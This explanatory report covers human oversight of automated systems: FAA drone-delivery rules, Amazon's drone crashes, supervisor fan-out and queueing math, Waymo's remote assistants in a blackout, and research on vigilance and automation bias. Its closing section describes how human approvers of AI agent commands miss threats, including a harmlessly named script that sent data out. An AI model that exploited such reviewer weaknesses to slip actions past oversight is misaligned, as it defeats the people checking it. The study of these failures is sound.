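# Human oversight of automated systems that people can no longer check action by action

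## Who checks a drone delivery

Human oversight of an automated system means the arrangements by which people monitor it and can correct, stop or overrule it. Delivery drones, robotaxis and AI software can now act in such numbers, or so quickly, that nobody can check every action, so people have to oversee them in other ways.

Package delivery by drone is a useful first case because American regulators have had to write down who is responsible for each part of a flight that has no pilot on board and that nobody on the ground can see from end to end. Aviation law calls this flight beyond visual line of sight, or BVLOS. Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year this way by the end of 2030, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025). At one package per flight, that would be about 1.4 million flights a day. At that volume, most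 of the checking has to be done through software, routine procedures and reviews after the fact.

Eight parties help check a drone delivery: the manufacturer, the onboard software, two people at the operating company (a flight coordinator and an operations supervisor), a data service that keeps drones apart, and three federal agencies.

### The present rules and the proposed ones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, has no rule specifically for routine drone deliveries. Companies operate under Part 135, the aviation regulations for charter and small cargo airlines. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, an applicant needs an airspace authorization, an environmental review, an exemption or waiver that lets the drone fly out of sight, and an air carrier certificate, which takes five phases of review.

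Most of the tailoring happens in the exemption. One letter from the FAA to UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, cites an exemption from all or part of 26 sections of the regulations, including rules on pilot certificates, airworthiness and minimum altitudes. In return, the company flies under numbered conditions, and it was asking to amend some numbered as high as 63. Each operator therefore has almost its own set of rules. This helps oversight because FAA staff look at a particular aircraft and a particular operation before anyone flies, but it also takes a lot of paperwork. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator that manages 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going.

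A proposal by the FAA (2025), issued jointly with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), would replace this case-by-case system with a standing rule called Part 108. An operator would need either a permit, which would be quicker to get and cover lower-risk work, or a certificate. According to *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, a delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. It could fly them over areas up to the third of five population-density categories. Pilot Institute describes the third category as areas within a mile of a group of 25 or more people.

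A company that wanted to exceed any of those limits would need a certificate. FAA staff would then examine the operation more closely, and the company would have to run an FAA-accepted training program and a safety management system, a documented routine for finding and reducing its own risks. Amazon's current drone, the MK30, weighs about 80 pounds, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), so Amazon would need a certificate no matter how few drones it flew.

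None of this is in force. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a rule and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and in January 2026 it reopened the comment period to hear more about which aircraft should give way to which. The final text went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. Congress's deadline of 7 December passed without a rule, and the review was still open the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had also missed an earlier deadline set by an executive order, which fell on 2 April 2026 by DLA Piper's count. The final text may differ from the proposal in any of the details below.

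### Before takeoff

The first check on a drone delivery is of the aircraft's design, long before anyone places an order. Under the proposed Part 108, the manufacturer would test its design against standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts, then declare that the aircraft complies. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, these drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. FAA staff would mostly judge the standard and the declaration. According to Pilot Institute's summary of the proposal, manufacturers would also test and inspect every aircraft they build, and FAA staff could look further by requesting access to their facilities, data and documents.

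The operating company would ask the FAA to approve the area where it plans to fly, giving the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, the sites for takeoff, landing and loading, and the procedure for a drone that loses contact. The FAA would approve the area, but not the route to a particular back garden. On the day of a flight, the company's staff would have to read the official notices to pilots for the route and, in the fact sheet's words, "identify and mitigate any hazards".

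Within the company, the operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, for compliance with the rules and for staff training, but does not watch individual flights.

The TSA would vet supervisors, coordinators and some other staff through a security threat assessment, which may include a watchlist check, an immigration check and a fingerprint search of criminal records. Delivery companies would also need a limited security program from the agency, and Pilot Institute expects TSA staff to have the power to audit and inspect. These measures guard against sabotage and theft but don't affect whether a drone will hit something.

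For each flight, the operator submits a block of airspace with a start and an end time. Shortly before departure, traffic software checks for overlaps with other blocks so that operators can resolve them before the drones meet. An automated data service provider, a type of company that the FAA would approve and regulate, would run the software. An operator may act as its own provider. Amazon both makes and flies the MK30, so it could be the manufacturer, the operator and the data service provider.

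### In the air

Once the drone is in the air, software does nearly all of the checking. Onboard systems keep the aircraft stable and on course, and detect and avoid other aircraft. The data service can compare the actual track with the planned one ("conformance monitoring" in the proposal). FAA controllers take no part because the agency doesn't provide direct air traffic service to these flights.

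The fact sheet describes how drones should automatically avoid "cooperating" aircraft, which broadcast their position by radio. Some old light aircraft lack the equipment to do this. The FAA proposed that, away from airports and outside the busiest airspace and the densest cities, these aircraft should give way to drones. That would move a check from the machine to a human pilot, who would have to spot a small drone by eye. AOPA, the main association of private pilots in the United States, wants drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The fact sheet has no matching requirement for cranes and cables, which do not broadcast either, beyond the operator's general duty to deal with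 hazards.

The only human check during the flight is the flight coordinator, who watches the aircraft and intervenes if something looks unsafe. Engineers call this being "on the loop" because the person can step in, but the drone does not wait for approval. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the drone's make and model, and five hours every 12 months to stay current. Shifts could last up to 14 hours, within a 50-hour week. One coordinator could watch several drones at once, and the manufacturer's manual would state how many. The FAA wants the controls kept simple enough that the coordinator has little to do.

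Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need a pilot certificate, which is one of the more disputed parts of the proposal. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL (2025), reasons that with more autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", and that the industry already relies on technology because nobody on board can take charge. DroneUp, a drone operator, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It argues that a new title like flight coordinator lacks the rigor of established posts such as chief pilot, and it wants the FAA to hold coordinators to an existing Part 135 training standard.

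The two sides seem to have different jobs in mind. If the coordinator may have to take over and fly, a pilot's training matters a lot. If the coordinator can only order a drone to land or hold the next one on the ground, noticing trouble and deciding quickly matter more. Five hours on the type is weak evidence of either skill. A pilot certificate may not be much better evidence, but the FAA could at least revoke it if the coordinator was careless.

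### After landing

The operator keeps the flight record. Under Part 108 it would contain the date, time, duration and purpose of the flight; the drone's registration; the path, including origin, destination and altitudes; the landing locations; and the names of the staff assigned. The operator would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training. Data services would keep their test data and a history of software revisions. According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would have to collect flight data, store it for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request.

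The FAA would receive much less without asking. Operators would send in aggregate flight data every month. They would also report unplanned landings, loss of control or contact, malfunctions that take a drone into airspace where it should not be, failures of the data service, certain security breaches, and any operation that does more than $500 of damage to property. Pilot Institute gives the deadlines as 10 days for safety events and 96 hours for security ones. The $500 threshold is low enough that a collision with almost any property would probably cross it.

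The fact sheet covers only the highlights of the proposal. As it describes the flight record, the record would name the coordinator but not show what was on the coordinator's screen, which alerts came up or how long the person took to react. Reporting also depends on a person or sensor noticing an event. If a drone climbs past an unseen cable with a foot to spare and flies home, the flight counts as normal under every item on the list. Pilot Institute expects near misses to be reportable as well, but that would still leave out any that went undetected.

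If the flight ends in an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may investigate. The board is independent of the FAA and has no regulatory power. Its investigators determine the probable cause and recommend changes. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the board's task as investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, so its role in checking drone deliveries depends on what counts as an accident.

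### Tolleson, 1 October 2025

Amazon delivers from a depot in Tolleson, Arizona, near Phoenix. In October 2025 it was flying MK30s there under Part 135 with an FAA exemption, so what follows happened under the present rules. The NTSB wrote a factual account of each of two collisions. An independent site, NTSB Reports, reproduces the account of the first drone's flight, and a second page on NTSB Reports has the other drone's. Together they give this sequence, in local time:

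| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A 275-ton mobile crane arrives at a jobsite about 1.25 miles northeast of the depot |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning rooftop scan of the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane; its operator later puts the height at about 197 feet |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone powers up at the depot |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the depot, heading north |
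| 09:48:08 | It turns east |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet above the ground, 150 feet west of the crane; the crane operator feels an impact and halts work |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves, also heading north |
| 09:57:30 | It turns east |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to fall from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next rooftop scan is due |

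A battery caught fire on the ground. Nobody was hurt, and the crane had paint marks but no structural damage.

The morning scan could not have found the crane's boom, because it had not been raised yet. But the crane had already been at the site for almost an hour and a half, and a crew that also asked what might go up that day might have noticed it. Once raised, the boom stood for about two hours before the first collision, and on Amazon's schedule it could have stood for another two before the next scan. Hourly scans would very likely have found it.

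It is unclear why the aircraft's own sensors did not prevent the collision. The morning was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility. According to DroneXL's report on the crash, the MK30 carries cameras and sensors meant to detect things as small as clotheslines. DroneXL took the collision as a sign that either those systems or the preflight planning had failed. Amazon's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had finished its own review and was confident there was no issue with the drones or the technology behind them. That could be true if the MK30 looks for obstacles mainly when it descends to deliver, and at cruising height depends on people having surveyed the route, but this is a guess. The NTSB's accounts contain no sensor data that would settle the question. They also give conflicting heights for the impact, since the flight data put the first drone at about 200 feet, while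 the crane operator estimated between 150 and 165.

Traffic software of the kind Part 108 calls for would not have prevented the first collision. The two drones left nine minutes apart and were never in each other's way. The first drone was at its planned height until its data stopped, so a monitor comparing its track with the plan would probably have shown a normal flight. An official notice about the crane could have helped, but the NTSB's accounts don't mention one.

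The second collision was much easier to prevent. The second drone left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. It apparently took the same route and crashed 99 seconds after departure, exactly as the first had. A rule to hold the next drone whenever one stops sending data would have kept it on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane. A flight coordinator or very simple software could apply that rule, and the operations supervisor would be responsible for having made it a standing instruction.

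It is unknown whether anyone tried. The NTSB's accounts contain nothing about the people monitoring the flights, including how many there were, how many drones each had, whether an alarm went off at 09:49, or who had the authority to stop a departure. Someone may have seen the loss of contact at once and spent seven minutes trying to restore it, which would be understandable, or nobody may have noticed. The crane operator knew within seconds that something had hit the boom, and was still assessing the damage when the second drone arrived. The accounts contain no mention of a call to Amazon or of any number to call.

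Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on Thursday, the day after the crash, and planned to resume them on Friday. It also added more human checks before flights, which its spokesperson called "enhanced visual landscape inspections", to watch for moving obstructions such as cranes. NTSB staff opened a Class 3 investigation. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* explains that this level is meant to bring out underlying safety issues, but the staff's factual accounts give no probable cause.

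AOPA told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists", in a comment quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The association was campaigning against parts of Part 108 at the time, but it was surely right on this point, because the plans for both flights were missing the boom's position. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a single fault that makes many machines fail in the same way, so adding more drones does not average it out.

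### Where investigation begins

Ten months earlier, two other MK30s had crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, the second did the same from 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes: "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

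The sources agree that the software update played a role, but they disagree about rain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drones' lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) more prone to false readings in rain, which led the software to treat the aircraft as having landed. It also noted that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor fitted to the previous model. According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

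The crashes happened on test flights, so in one sense the manufacturer's check worked, because the fault appeared over a test range rather than a suburb. Amazon suspended its commercial deliveries the following January, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason". DroneXL reports that deliveries resumed in April, after the FAA had approved software fixes. Of all the cases here, that approval comes closest to government staff checking the flight software itself, and it came after two aircraft had crashed.

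A smaller mishap gets less attention. On 18 November 2025, in Waco, Texas, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away after leaving a package in a customer's backyard. The software then carried out what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* describes this as a built-in feature that lands the aircraft immediately when something unexpected happens. Amazon itself reported the strike. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not. Daleo reports in the FLYING article that the board considered it a "non-action event", below its threshold. No one was hurt, and Amazon told Reuters there was no widespread loss of internet service, so the NTSB's decision is easy to defend on the damage alone.

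It is harder to defend given what might have been learned. On 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone struck a fiber-optic cable and lost a propeller as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. It landed on the roof of a neighbor's outbuilding, tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut power to a house to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The FAA is investigating again, and this time the NTSB has also taken an interest. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the board is investigating, while The Machine Record reports that it is "gathering information".

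As in Waco a year before, the drone made its delivery, climbed and hit an overhead cable. An NTSB investigation of the first strike would have produced a probable cause and possibly a recommendation about how drones leave a backyard, though it might not have prevented the second strike. But the board sorts cases largely by the severity of the outcome, and a common-cause error that does little harm the first time can do serious harm the next.

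The customer, Jim Brennan, was watching the drone and did see the Michigan collision coming. Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, quotes him: "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire." Like the crane operator in Tolleson, he was in the best position to notice the hazard but had no obvious way to stop the aircraft.

### Who audits what

An audit, in the strict sense, is a check after the fact by someone who did not run the system. Government staff audit companies and crashes this way, but no agency reviews ordinary flights one by one, and nothing in the FAA's summary of Part 108 would require one to start. The FAA examines an operator before it begins flying. Under Part 108, it would then receive the operator's monthly totals and incident reports, and could ask a manufacturer for more information. The TSA would inspect security arrangements.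 The NTSB investigates accidents that meet its threshold.

The operator checks almost everything about a particular flight: whether the route is clear that morning, whether the drone is fit to fly, whether the coordinator is competent and, after a crash, whether it is safe to continue. The company is judging its own work, so these checks are not audits. In Tolleson, it reached its conclusion within about a day. A certificate under Part 108 would require the company to carry out and document these checks, which could help a later investigator.

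As far as the public documents show, nobody audits flights that ended well by luck, or how people monitor flights. No published rule or report in these cases would let an outsider find out whether a coordinator was looking at the right screen at 09:49 on 1 October 2025, or what that person could have done about the second drone in the remaining seven minutes.

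## How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines, such as delivery drones, that one person can supervise at once. It depends mainly on neglect time, which is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it running acceptably again.

### The fan-out formula

Two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from the share of a person's time that one machine takes up. Each machine goes through a cycle of one neglect time and one interaction time, so the share is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

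fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone flies for 20 minutes between problems, and each problem takes a coordinator 30 seconds to resolve, the coordinator has time to deal with 40 other drones while the first flies unattended. One coordinator could therefore supervise 41 drones.

The same drone can have a different fan-out in a different place. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot's neglect time gets shorter as obstacles get denser. Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, and a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down.

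The result is an upper limit, because a coordinator could handle 41 of these drones only if each problem started just as the previous one ended, leaving no idle time. If a storm made all 41 drones request help at once, the last would have to wait through 40 interactions of 30 seconds each, or 20 minutes, and its battery might run out before then.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. The first two take longer with more machines, and they suspect that understanding each new situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next machine for the operator, but it can choose badly. For example, if it ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list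 when the best course may be to abandon it.

### Waiting in a queue

Requests bunch up by chance even without a storm. Suppose 50 drones each send one request an hour, at random, and one person answers them in order. A request takes 60 seconds on average, but some take much less and some much more. The person is then busy for an average of 50 minutes in every hour. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is the share of time the person is busy, divided by the difference between the number of requests they could handle in an hour and the number that arrive. Here that is 50/60 divided by (60 − 50), which is one-twelfth of an hour, or five minutes.

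| Drones | Share of time busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 43 seconds |
| 42 | 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |

The fan-out formula would give a limit of about 60 drones in this case. Going from 25 to 50 drones doubles the work but makes the average wait seven times as long.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every request took 60 seconds, the average wait with 50 drones would halve to two and a half minutes. The model also keeps the rate of requests constant however long the queue gets. If a waiting drone sends no further requests, the average wait with 50 drones falls to just under three minutes. In both cases, the wait still grows much faster than the number of drones.

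Some requests wait far longer than the average. In the simple model with 50 drones, about a quarter of requests would wait longer than the roughly seven minutes Amazon had to stop the second drone in Tolleson, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with 25 drones. A well-designed display would put a lost drone at the head of the queue, but only if somebody had decided beforehand that it should come before other requests.

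### What experiments have found

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for ten targets. Some of the first paid participants didn't try very hard, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people competed, each with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

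| Type of robot | Fan-out, denser obstacles (35%) | Fan-out, sparser obstacles (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots and easier mazes both helped, as the formula predicts, but even with the best combination, people kept only about half of the 18 robots moving. When Olsen and Wood gave people a lower-resolution display that made them scroll around the maze, the effort per robot rose by 25% to 46%.

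They also found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They first timed how long robots could run alone before getting stuck, but this overestimated neglect time. People stepped in earlier, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to find its own way. A cautious supervisor therefore has a lower fan-out than the machine's abilities would suggest, which may be good if the caution is justified.

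These robots never crashed, and a stuck one cost only time. For aircraft, waiting is more dangerous. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here includes the time an aircraft queues while the operator helps another, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In the example of 41 drones, an average wait of one minute would cut the fan-out to 14.

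Cummings and Mitchell's experiment used a two-screen simulation of a military mission. Each operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft that flew planned routes to attack air defenses. The operator replanned when threats or targets changed, and in some cases had to arm and fire the weapons by hand. Cummings and Mitchell then estimated how many aircraft a person could handle, with and without the waits. Including the waits lowered the estimates by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated version that needed the operator only for exceptions. Lapses of attention caused more of the delay than queues did.

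Every operator supervised four aircraft, so the experiment is better evidence that waits matter than of what happens with 40. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. In the table above, an operator reaches 70% at 42 drones. A simulation with 42 US Navy personnel supports a similar threshold. They redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while doing other tasks, and those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation.

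One person can supervise more machines when one instruction covers many of them. The formula's limit doesn't apply in this case because the person interacts with the group rather than with each machine, but the person also knows much less about what any one machine is doing. In field exercises at US military training sites, one person deployed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. Oregon State University compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play for the whole group and makes small adjustments. The commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload.

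### The ratios regulators allow

American approvals for flying beyond visual line of sight have traditionally covered one drone per pilot. In September 2025 the FAA allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones made by the American company Skydio. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) reports that a New York power utility received a similar approval in January 2026, and that 12 police and sheriff's departments followed in March under a faster process. Player and Stoltz both work on regulation for Skydio, which wants to sell more drones.

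Player and Stoltz say that the FAA's central question is how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without making them less safe. Skydio relies mostly on automation. Its drones avoid obstacles and return when the battery runs low or the connection fails. The pilot sees all of them on one screen and can pause them, make them descend or bring them home with a single click. They also fly low, typically within 200 feet of the ground or 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft are rare.

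DroneXL (2026) points out that the announcement did not include the conditions of the waivers, so it is hard to judge what evidence about workload the FAA accepted or why it chose four. Four is low compared with the example of 41, but police work differs from delivery. A pilot following an emergency through a drone's camera may interact with the drone almost continuously.

Delivery pilots have less to do for each aircraft. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes pilots who oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. They monitor the weather, other air traffic and the health of the system, and respond to alerts, without a joystick or live video. If a drone needs to be moved on its charging pad, local staff do it. Blanks does not give a ratio of drones to pilots.

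Australia's default is also one drone per pilot. An operator that wants more needs approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), which publishes no standard ratio. CASA's *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024) explains that an inspector begins with a desk review of the application. At a minimum, the review covers:

- how the company trains and checks its crew
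- the crew's experience and qualifications
- the risks in the air and on the ground that come from flying several drones, and what the company will do about them
- the drone's design, limits and failsafes
- the controls and displays, and the limits of human performance

For a new or riskier operation, such as a drone light show, CASA then generally lets the company train and test in a quiet area. An inspector usually visits before full approval to check whether the crew follow their procedures, including emergency ones, and whether the failsafes work.

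It makes sense to consider factors such as the display and the type of drone before setting a ratio, since a ratio that is safe with one combination may be unsafe with another. The drawback is that the public has no standard to compare an approval against.

CASA's guidance also warns that a faulty drone can be hard to find among many, and that sometimes the only safe option is to end every flight. The supervisor then gives one command instead of dealing with dozens of drones separately. That suits a light show over a closed field, and CASA generally expects these operations to stay above ground that the operator controls. Over a suburb, bringing down 41 delivery drones at once could itself hurt people.

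### Waymo's remote assistants

At the robotaxi company Waymo, by contrast, nobody watches a particular car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software sends a request to remote assistants when it is uncertain. The assistants offer advice, which the software can accept or reject, and the software keeps driving throughout.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American center, and about 250 milliseconds for an overseas one. The difference would matter a lot if assistants steered the cars, but it matters much less when they advise a stationary car.

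The total of 70 includes a US-based team that handles crashes and emergencies. Its members could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that they had done so only in training. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey, who investigated seven companies, that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

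The ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is a poor basis for comparison with the drone example, despite the similar numbers, because the cars are not all on the road at once and some of the 70 assistants have other duties. If every car were out and every assistant answered requests, each car could get at most 84 seconds of help an hour. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out the neglect time or how close the assistants are to overload.

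Sharing assistants across the fleet shortens the wait for help. In the earlier model, the average wait is about 2 minutes 16 seconds if two people answer requests from 100 drones in one queue, compared with 5 minutes if each handles a separate group of 50. The shared queue is faster because one person can take the next request while the other is stuck on a long one. A pool of dozens of assistants shortens the wait further, as long as the requests have unrelated causes.

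A quick answer can still be wrong. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The case shows that the software will not always reject bad advice. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and hold local rather than American driver's licenses, which the office considers a safety risk. The office does not know whether the assistant in the school bus case was one of them.

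### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant before crossing. This puts a person "in the loop", meaning the car waits for approval before it acts.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began getting cars parked or back to their depots faster.

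Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. One car could make several stops, so some news reports and city documents were wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark traffic signals.

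The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), an average of more than eight for each car in the area. A car that got an answer at one intersection could therefore soon need another a few blocks away. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, 70 assistants doing nothing else and each answering one request a minute would have cleared the queue in about 12 minutes. The backlog lasted much longer, probably because new requests kept arriving. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the response times.

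A queue also formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). A California law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

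Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the main problem. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, and stopping to check is a reasonable rule for one uncertain car. But several hundred cars followed that rule in the same blackout, which caused the same problem as the storm that makes all 41 drones request help at once.

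Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time may not see which cars those are. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this blocking either, because it treats every machine as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It said it had set up the confirmations in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The change should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks. That is a good trade if the assistants nearly always approved the crossing anyway, but Waymo has not published how often they refused.

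At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company could bring in more assistants when demand rises and had improved staffing for major incidents. They could not say how many people it had added.

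## Why people who watch automation miss its errors

A supervisor with few machines and plenty of time can still miss a visible error. Attention fades over a long watch. People also overlook things that rarely happen, tend to accept what a machine proposes, and lose skills they no longer use. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Attention fades during a watch

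During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, a laboratory version of monitoring work, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on how well tank crews and others keep watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

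When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer of the signals among them, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. They can produce harmless events much faster than a radar set.

The decline varies by job. In several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Watching many drones on one screen, as a flight coordinator does, may be more like these experiments than like the Clock Test. But the 14-hour shifts in the FAA's proposed drone rule are far longer than any of these experiments.

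Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals the longer they watch, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background. They may detect signals just as well but want stronger evidence before they report one. Or they may stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations because it reduces both correct and false reports. If they have stopped looking, a clearer display probably won't help much, but an interruption might.

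### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who have just started work miss things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial images of baggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that real targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport checks.

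People seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. If nearly every bag is harmless, "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and searchers learn to give it faster. Eye-movement studies covered in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. They also become less willing to call a doubtful object a threat.

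Raising fewer alarms is a reasonable response to false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would flag 90 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. Most people who were wrong that often would start to raise fewer alarms, and would then miss more of the dangerous actions.

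### Accepting what the machine proposes

In the Clock Test and the baggage searches, people judged for themselves. But when a machine has already proposed an answer, people tend to accept it even if other evidence shows it is wrong. This is called automation bias.

The classic experiments put professional pilots in flight simulators. Some pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, and some followed faulty prompts without checking them against other instruments. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, error rates were about 55% when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the automation's error.

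A browser game produced a similar result with coding agents. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions by players who had to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The threat they missed most often was a command to run a script with the harmless name "analyze". Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the request, including a line that sent data to an outside server.

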